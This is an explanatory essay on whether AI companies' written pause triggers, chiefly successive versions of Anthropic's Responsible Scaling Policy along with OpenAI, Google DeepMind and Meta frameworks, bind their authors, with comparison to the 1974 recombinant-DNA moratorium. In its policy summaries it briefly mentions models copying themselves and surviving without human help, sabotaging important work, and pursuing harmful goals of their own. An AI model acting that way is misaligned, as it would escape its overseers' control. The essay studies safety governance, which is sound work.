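# Whether explicit pause triggers set AI scaling policies apart from earlier self-regulation

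## What is a pause trigger, and when does it bind its author?

A pause trigger is a condition, written in advance, that obliges someone to stop an activity if the condition is met. Operators of nuclear reactors have worked under such conditions for decades. Since 2023, several AI companies have published their own, which say that if a model proves to have a dangerous ability the company cannot yet contain, the company will stop training or releasing models until it can. Critics and defenders disagree about whether these promises differ from earlier self-regulation by scientists and industries. Much of the disagreement is about whether the people who wrote such a promise ever had to stop because of it.

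### From capability to safeguard to stop

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer makes it in stages. In pre-training, which takes the most time and money according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the model processes a huge dataset and acquires its basic abilities. Further training adjusts how it responds to people and sharpens particular skills. The resulting model is stored as a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model without the developer's permission. Release, or deployment, means letting people use the model, including the developer's own staff. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the proposal that gave AI pause triggers their general form, uses "scaling" to mean any advance in capability beyond what exists, whether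 it comes from larger training runs or from other sources such as better tools or prompting.

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to prevent this misuse by monitoring users, restricting use or training the model to refuse. It would also need security good enough to stop any malicious actor from stealing the weights. A developer that can do both may continue. One that cannot prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. One that cannot secure the weights must protect them as well as it can and build no further models with that ability until its security is good enough.

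Developers publish rules of this kind in a safety framework. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy, so people often call any such document an RSP. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. It credits Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, with the usual summary of their logic, the "if-then commitment", which says that if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. The formula doesn't specify what happens when a model has X and the developer lacks Y. A pause trigger covers that case, and METR asked developers to say explicitly whether they were prepared to pause. Their answers have differed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks vary in their thresholds, in how often developers test, and in whether the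 listed measures extend to deleting a model's weights or only to pausing development.

A capability threshold therefore differs from a pause trigger. A developer that crosses the threshold must have stronger safeguards in place, and must pause only if it lacks them. A company that prepares in time can pass one threshold after another without pausing, as the people who designed these policies hoped, so the absence of a pause does not by itself show that a framework failed.

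### The legitimisation charge

Critics say that such frameworks make continued scaling respectable. A similar charge has been made against the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California, where biologists recommended rules for recombinant DNA, which splices genetic material from different organisms. Forty years later, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the scientists had considered only the risk they knew how to handle, accidental escape from the laboratory, and had recommended containment so that research could go on. The scientists kept biosecurity and ethics off the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. According to the article, many American biomedical scientists saw successful self-regulation as a tactic for avoiding early legislation, and it worked. Senator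 Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists were making public policy "in private".

The charge has some basis in logic and history. A rule about how to do a hazardous thing safely assumes that someone will do it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act and below which people may accept the risk, so a threshold also grants permission. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who moved from the Manhattan Project to commercial nuclear power, proposed an upper limit for the nuclear industry of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life. A plant under the limit could run. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that the American nuclear thresholds licensed a hazardous technology, but defend them because the public had a say through elected representatives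 and regulators, who helped to set them while engineers supplied the estimates. They object that AI developers now both set the thresholds and estimate the risks.

Two critics made the charge against AI frameworks within weeks of the first one. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) objected first to the name, since "responsible scaling" assumes the result of the safety test before anyone has run it. simeon_c, who worked on AI standards, expected companies to push for a weak version and policymakers to accept it, because it would imply that capability and safety do not conflict. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, focused on the burden of proof. In other high-risk industries a company must show that its plans are safe, whereas under a scaling policy development continues until a test finds danger.

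Both also attacked METR's suggestion that a developer might keep scaling, despite inadequate protection, if it judged the risk from rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. This is a competitor clause, which simeon_c called the "white knight clause", objecting that every company thinks it is one of the good ones. The clause does require the developer to be candid, but it applies in a race against less careful rivals, which is also when a developer would most want to escape its promise to stop.

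### The reply

Defenders conceded a good deal of this. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind its proposal, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies could not replace regulation and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He also wrote that a global, enforced pause covering hardware would reduce risk further.

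Christiano argues that developers lack the science to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk and the security even to train them safely, so they will have to pause at some point unless protection improves. He thinks a company should therefore say publicly now what would make it stop. That gives the company an urgent reason to build the missing safeguards and gives outsiders something definite to examine and criticise. He thought even a rough policy like Anthropic's raises the probability of a pause if the safeguards come too slowly. He also suggested that very good policies might cut risk tenfold. When a commenter called the figure wild, he replied that he had been imagining international coordination to regulate AI, so the estimate is weak evidence about promises that companies make and enforce themselves.

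Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who disclosed that he had helped draft the company's policy, defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have in mind some condition that would end it, and might as well ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He thought anyone without such a condition wants a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but considered unrealistic. He saw it as an advantage that the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, because he thought companies give up future value more readily than present value.

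Because the promise requires little of its author on the day of signing, it is also weak evidence of what the author will do when a model meets the condition and a training run is waiting. Revisiting Hubinger's essay in early 2025, one reader wrote that voluntary commitments seemed unlikely to make companies pause alone until they were reasonably safe, and that scaling policies enforced by regulation would better deserve the essay's title. Hubinger answered that government enforcement had been part of his plan from the start. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, a change that *Silent Revision* (2026) traces through successive versions of its policy.

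Replying to simeon_c, Hubinger said the real disagreement was over whether adopting these policies makes stronger regulation easier or harder to pass later. A record of halts can't settle that, but it can test the narrower claim that a written commitment to stop sets the frameworks apart from earlier self-regulation. The charge of legitimisation loses much of its force if developers met their own conditions for pausing and stopped work they wanted to do. If they instead changed the conditions whenever a model came close to meeting them, the critics were right on the most important point.

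### Three things called a pause

Some halts start immediately. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and UA.News noted that smaller-scale research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for a pause in all AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for an international agreement. An immediate halt can also have a condition for ending. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky sketched a pause that would end once it was clear how to advance some distance with negligible catastrophic risk, and would resume before anyone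 went further. He thought this sequence might plausibly last decades.

A promise to halt if a condition is met stops nothing until that condition is met, which may never happen. Safety frameworks are promises of this kind. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz offered "Conditional Pause Commitments" as an alternative name, though he doubted that any company had yet shown an adequate policy on what it would train, as distinct from what it would release. Several developers can also make such a promise together. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model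 predicts the next piece of text. He did not give a number for the initial limit, and without one nobody can tell whether a developer has reached it.

An outside order to stop applies whether or not the party receiving it agrees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, can order a reactor to shut down. Miotti wanted governments to ban training any AI system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, around the size of ChatGPT by the paper's estimate, except inside a single international project. Amodei's November essay proposed a milder law that would let a regulator block the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

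Debaters easily switch between these meanings. Hubinger's title, for example, calls a conditional promise a pause. After readers complained, METR edited its proposal to avoid suggesting that a conditional pause is a good substitute for an immediate, global and reliable one. The types can also combine. A company applying to operate a US reactor proposes its own operating limits, which become legally binding on it once the regulator approves them.

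### When a halt binds its author

A halt is author-binding if its author would otherwise have done the work, the work stopped, and it stayed stopped until the author's stated condition for ending the halt was met. Each requirement rules out something that can look like restraint. A company that promises not to do what it had no plans or means to do gives up nothing, so the evidence has to include a schedule, a budget or work already under way. A company may also halt one activity but continue the one that matters, for instance by withholding a model from customers while training its successor. And a halt that ends because its author grew impatient, or rewrote the condition partway through, shows only that the author could stop for a while.

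Who could rewrite the terms and what consequences a breach would have had should be recorded separately. Neither fact decides whether a particular halt was binding, since an author free to change its rules may still choose to keep them, but both affect whether it would do so again under more pressure. AI developers have been almost free to set and change their own terms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that the laboratories write the commitments, define the risks and choose the tests, and that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences. In 2023, Christiano had considered Anthropic's amendment procedure, which consisted of publication and board approval, much better than nothing, but he wanted effective independent oversight.

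In this invented example, a pause trigger binds its author. Tarn, an AI developer, promises that if one of its models passes seven of ten tasks in a test of weapons-related biology, it will start no larger training run until an outside firm has spent thirty days trying and failing to steal the model's weights. In March a model passes eight tasks. Tarn has already rented computers and assigned staff for a larger run in April, but it postpones the run and leaves the computers idle. The outside firm breaks in on its first attempt. Tarn fixes the vulnerability, a second attempt fails after thirty days, and the run begins in July.

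Small changes to the story alter the verdict. If the computers were not due until August, Tarn lost nothing by waiting and the halt was not author-binding. If the board replaced the thirty-day attack in May with "a satisfactory internal review" and started training the next morning, Tarn did stop for a month, but it abandoned its terms once they became expensive. If Tarn saw the scores climbing in January, hurried its security work and passed the outside test before April, no halt took place, but the trigger may still have done what Christiano hoped it would. The May version also shows why the power to amend needs its own entry. Tarn's board could change the rule by a vote, though it would get some bad press. If a regulator had written the same thirty days into a licence, the board could not have voted them away, and training the next morning would have broken the law.

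## What did AI developers promise to stop, and on what conditions?

Anthropic's first policy had the same parts as Tarn's invented rule: a test, a requirement to stop, a condition for starting again, and a board that could change any of them. Later versions kept the name but changed nearly every part. Other developers made looser promises, and most of them kept more discretion over training than over release.

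### Anthropic's first version

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous ability but pose no real risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it succeeded on half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would judge a model's underlying knowledge and ignore its trained refusals, since a thief could remove those cheaply.

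Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures guard against the dangers of merely possessing a model, mostly by preventing theft of its weights, and Anthropic had to have them before training an ASL-3 model. Deployment measures guard against misuse by the model's users, and Anthropic had to have them before letting anyone, including its own staff, use the model. Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. In practice, the "and/or" meant that weak protection against misuse would delay a release and weak security would pause training. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the promise also covered making a model more capable on the same machines.

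A developer can't easily stop training exactly when a model becomes dangerous, because the model's ability grows during training and good tests take time. Anthropic therefore aimed to set its warning threshold a factor of six below the level it considered dangerous, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It promised to test after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch gains from later refinements. If the warning threshold is 1 unit and the danger level is 6, a model just below the threshold at one test can reach just under 4 units by the next. That test would trigger the warning before the model reached the danger level, so training could continue for a while as staff finished the evaluation.

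If a test raised the alarm and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and keep training. If they weren't ready, it had to pause training and assess how dangerous the model was. If staff concluded that the test had been too cautious, the company could write new tests, amend the policy and resume. If they concluded that the model was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put the containment measures for it in place. If a model had already reached that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would consider deleting them.

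Anthropic needed the exception for over-cautious tests, because tests designed to trigger early will sometimes trigger without good reason. But the company would have judged this itself while wanting to resume. Two requirements limited its discretion. Adopting new tests meant amending the policy, and the board had to approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee it. Anthropic also had to publish an amendment before acting on it. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported to the board and the trust each quarter on whether the company was following the policy.

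Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause. It promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so the lack of a definition could have delayed training. Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies.

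This version gave Anthropic very little room to relax its commitments because of competitors. A footnote ruled out measuring a model's danger against what other companies' models could already do, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Another passage allowed "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to defend against it. Anthropic would consult governments first and explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

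### How the promise looked by May 2025

Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and again in March and May 2025. Although these revisions considerably changed how the policy worked, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The burden of proof had moved in the direction critics such as Miotti wanted. Under version 1.0, Anthropic specified tests in advance, and training continued until one of them gave a warning. From October 2024 the company had to make the case that a model was well below each capability threshold, and if it could not, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether it had met this stricter standard, then informed the board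 and the trust. They also settled any ambiguity in the policy's wording.

Anthropic had also loosened its tests. It dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science couldn't support confident predictions about how large a buffer to require, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. On its policy updates page, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late, had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The lapses were small, but the new policy removed or relaxed several of the requirements Anthropic had missed.

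Anthropic no longer had to pause immediately if it lacked the required safeguards. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers, sending some requests to a weaker model, or storing the weights on an isolated network. If these measures were not enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

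Anthropic kept the training pause in a narrower form. If a model required the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not yet met it, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater ability. It would monitor any new model during pre-training and pause if its abilities became comparable to the existing model's. Training could continue once Anthropic had implemented the standard and established that it was enough for the new model. Under a footnote, meeting the security standard was sufficient to continue training even if the safeguards against misuse were still missing, so Anthropic could train a successor to a model that was still too dangerous to release.

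Changes to the security standard therefore also changed what would end a pause. Anthropic's May 2025 revision narrowed the range of thieves the standard had to keep out. The standard had previously made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the revision extended it to every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. Anthropic explained that the biological threat it had in mind came from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them, so theft by a few employees was a minor part of the risk. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

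The clause about rivals had become much broader. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in asking the US government to regulate. The new clause resembled the exception that METR had suggested in 2023. It no longer required an extreme emergency, consultation with governments or that AI should help with defence, so an ordinary competitor moving slightly faster could be enough to trigger it.

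Williams and Freund, whose analysis of the 2026 rewrite is discussed below, date this broadening to the second version of the policy, from October 2024. Anthropic's published list of the eleven most notable changes in that version does not mention it.

### What other developers promised

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the broadest promise jointly when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless it could reduce them, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitment covered training as well as release and made no exception for companies facing reckless competitors. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had reached them, and the signatories created no body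 to check those decisions. Anthropic later said its scaling policy helped satisfy the Seoul commitments, although by then the policy let it lower its safeguards because of a rival.

OpenAI had already published a Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023. Its staff would score each model, before and after applying safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could overturn the decision.

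The April 2025 version simplified the scale to two levels, High and Critical, and OpenAI stopped using it to track persuasion. Models with High capability needed safeguards before release, and models with Critical capability needed them during development too. OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. This is one of the more definite training triggers in any framework because it applies by default until the company has written an adequate standard.

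The 2025 version also introduced a competitor clause. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this and judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These terms are tighter than Anthropic's were at the time, because Anthropic had not promised to remain safer than the rival and could act when the rival was only about to cross a threshold.

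Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to show when a model is approaching one. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning before adequate protection was ready, it would pause deployment or development, or adopt extra measures such as more precise tests. By February 2025 it said only that its response "may involve" such a pause. Internal governance bodies approve the response, and they must accept a written case that a model at a critical level is safe before the company releases it. A September 2025 revision extended this requirement to some large-scale uses inside the company.

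Google DeepMind was also the most open about tying its commitments to what other developers did. Its February 2025 text presented certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Anthropic took much the same position a year later.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model gave significant help towards one of the catastrophes it described, Meta would not release the model until safeguards had reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" such a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. The framework had no separate clause about competitors, but the word "uniquely" has much the same effect. If a rival's model or any other available tool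 gives attackers the same help, then on a plain reading Meta's condition for stopping development is no longer met.

| Document | What sets off a stop | What stops | What ends it | Who decides | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0, 2023 | Early-warning test, containment not ready | Training; release separately | Containment in place, or a finding that the test was too cautious | Company; board approves new tests | Extreme emergency only |
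| RSP 2.2, 2025 | Company can't show model is below threshold, safeguards not ready | Release; training of equal or stronger models if security falls short | Required standard met, or interim measures for release and storage | Chief executive and scaling officer | May lower safeguards if a rival crosses first, or is about to |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Score after safeguards | Release at high; development at critical | Safeguards lower the score | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | None |
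| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability without safeguards | Release at High; development too at Critical | Sufficient safeguards | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | May adjust, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Warning near a critical level, protection insufficient | Possibly release or development | Adequate protection | Internal governance bodies | Adoption may depend on others |
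| Meta, 2025 | Serious help towards a catastrophe | Release; development if help is unique and irreducible | Safeguards reduce risk | Senior leaders | Built into "uniquely" |
| Seoul, 2024 | Company's own threshold for intolerable risk | Training and release | Risk kept below threshold | Each company | None |

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the earlier text. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of other companies' actions from what it thought the whole industry should do. A table lists both for four kinds of dangerous ability: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, helping expert teams make novel ones, having the opportunity to sabotage important work, and automating research.

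Anthropic planned to do less itself than it recommended for the whole industry. For weapons, it would keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures. For sabotage, it would publish reports describing its models' abilities and its monitoring. It recommended that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that its models would not cause catastrophe. At the higher thresholds, this would probably require security at about Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that would protect model weights even against theft by states. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had expected to meet a standard against state-level thieves by itself, but it now wrote of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

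Two new documents were meant to make up for some of what Anthropic had given up. One, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment and other safety work. These include researching unconventional ways to protect model weights and keeping a complete record of important AI development activity, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic called them public goals, "not hard commitments". It said it would report whether it met them and would try not to weaken a goal merely because it couldn't achieve it.

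Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's released models and from internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The company must say in each report how much danger remains after its safeguards and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already create much of the risk, the board and the trust must explicitly approve it. Outside reviewers must examine any report that covers a model Anthropic calls "highly capable" if the public version omits important information.

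Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, the company's leaders had to have particular safeguards in place once a threshold was crossed, and had to restrict the model or stop if they didn't. Under version 3.0, crossing a threshold mostly obliges them to explain themselves. They may conclude that the risk is high and still proceed if they think the benefits are greater, as long as they say so.

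Duties to delay survive only in an appendix about competitors. They concern highly capable models, which version 3.0 defined, for the time being, as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Anthropic must delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
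- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

In a third situation, a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

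Neither duty covers an important case, in which Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, a careless rival is a few months behind, and neither company has adequate safeguards. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic has no secure lead, and the second applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic may then continue. It may also continue if it isn't sure how far behind the rival is, because both duties depend on clear or strong evidence that their conditions are met. The duties also don't cover a model that helps people design novel weapons but does not greatly speed up AI research.

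The condition for ending a delay is also unusual. A pause under version 1.0 was supposed to end when Anthropic had built the missing safeguards or shown that it didn't need them. A delay under the first duty can also end because a rival has caught up, even if nobody has made anything safer. Such a delay could still be author-binding.

### Four revisions in the next five months

Anthropic amended the new text four times between April and July 2026, as many versions as it had issued in the policy's first twenty months. Version 3.1, of 2 April, responded to readers who had found the wording unclear by adding that Anthropic remained free to pause in situations the appendix did not cover and "would strongly consider" doing so to improve safety. Anthropic said this had always been true, and the addition does not oblige it to pause. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power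 to ask for outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened outside oversight, though the trust still had only a right to be consulted when Anthropic changed the policy itself.

Version 3.3, dated 26 May, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Under the new version, a model had to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could do from start to finish what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The harm needed only to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic thus lowered the amount of harm required and arguably raised the capability required.

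Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 8 July, matters most for the duty to delay because it changed the definition the duty rests on. By then "highly capable" meant crossing the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress dramatically accelerates and automation is a likely reason.

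The second route requires progress to be running, or about to run, at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubled progress would bring a roughly 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible, in a way that makes further acceleration likely.

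Anthropic added, outside the appendix, that it would not regard the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would have been without them. It wanted the threshold to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might simply continue. It admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". If human-led research ran into serious difficulties and AI systems made up the whole shortfall, progress would therefore look ordinary and neither duty to delay would apply, unless the models could also replace the entire research staff.

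The same revision reduced the minimum audience for completely unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said it did this because some information was too sensitive to share with a growing workforce. The revision also required the company to disclose, at a high level, when it had redacted the public version.

### The dispute over the rewrite

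Anthropic gave two main reasons for abandoning its unilateral promise. The policy described a collective action problem in which the danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

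The other reason was that it had become harder than Anthropic expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) introduced the rewrite as a chance to keep what had worked in the old policy and fix its shortcomings, and AINews reported that this growing uncertainty was among the lessons the company drew. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said in a note on its updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it said that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgements than it liked.

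Version 3.0 then removed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The timing looks bad for Anthropic, since critics had predicted that companies would change their conditions when a model came close to meeting them. But crossing the threshold would not in itself have forced a pause. Anthropic would have had to meet the ASL-3 security standard and argue in writing that it had reduced the risks of models pursuing harmful goals of their own to an acceptable level. It had already begun to publish reports on these risks without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. Under version 3.0, it must still describe the risks but no longer has to show that they are acceptable.

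The argument from competition is more open to question. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Version 2.2 already let it lower its safeguards if a rival recklessly crossed a threshold or was about to, so it did not need a new policy to respond to that situation. The old clause did not allow Anthropic to reach a dangerous threshold first, without adequate safeguards, while its rivals were still some way behind. The new policy allows this unless Anthropic's lead is clear and significant.

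Williams and Freund take a position between the company and its harsher critics in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative but became more positive as they studied the text. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown the public and governments that the company thought the danger serious, and that a report admitting to high risk will not have the same effect. They worry less about this than others do because they had never thought a pause likely, and because the competitor clause had already made the whole commitment conditional.

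They also accept the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could bring very costly safeguards or a pause. As they see it, the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and then invoked the competitor clause, or dropped it and explained why. They reject using the clause because it would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot, and they prefer an honest withdrawal.

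That reasoning supports the new policy less than it appears to. Anthropic's leaders may still justify going ahead by saying that rivals create most of the danger, and they still gain from reaching that conclusion, though they must now publish the comparison and persuade the board and the trust. Williams and Freund themselves complain that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses its own redactions. They suggest easy improvements, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain ability. They also say that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it ought to campaign harder for regulation. And they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises and leave out the reports.

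The angriest objections concern trust. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. It cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would stop, Hubinger replied that "the conditions under which Anthropic commits to pausing in the RSP are very clear". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that he had meant only that it drew clear lines, and had never claimed the lines would not move.

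Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls obviously unworkable for a company with its aims. He also thinks it is right to hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thinks it better to announce a change openly than to break a rule silently just before a release, but he expects the change to leave other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. He argued that the new commitments still mattered because they offered more transparency that outsiders could check.

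Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on which version of the policy someone had in mind. Anthropic stated in every version that its board could amend the policy, so dropping the pause did not breach it. But the exception in the 2023 text was for a rogue state about to destroy the world, so its readers had good reason to think that ordinary competition would not release Anthropic from its promise. Anthropic added a release for competition in a footnote in October 2024, sixteen months before it plainly told the public that it would no longer pause alone. Employees who still called the policy binding after October 2024 were describing the earlier version.

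Mowshowitz has promised that if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period, and the pause significantly hurts the company, he will say publicly that he was wrong.

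## Did the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA stop the scientists who called for it?

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers can join a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. If they put the plasmid into a bacterium, the bacterium's descendants can carry the gene too.

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in some animals, to bacterial DNA. The next step would have been to put the result into *E. coli*, the standard bacterium for this work, which also lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and colonise people. Berg was annoyed, as Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case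 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI. But he consulted colleagues, found that most of them shared the worry, and postponed the experiment. Mertz gave up what she had thought was a really good thesis project.

The worry spread in the summer of 1973, when Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told a conference about a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. Attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. Baltimore (2022), a virologist who joined him, recalled that the academy was slow to respond, that Berg telephoned a few people himself, and that they wrote their statement in a day of meetings. They met in April 1974 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the tumour-virus experiment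 Berg had given up. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these requests shocked Berg.

### What the signatories deferred

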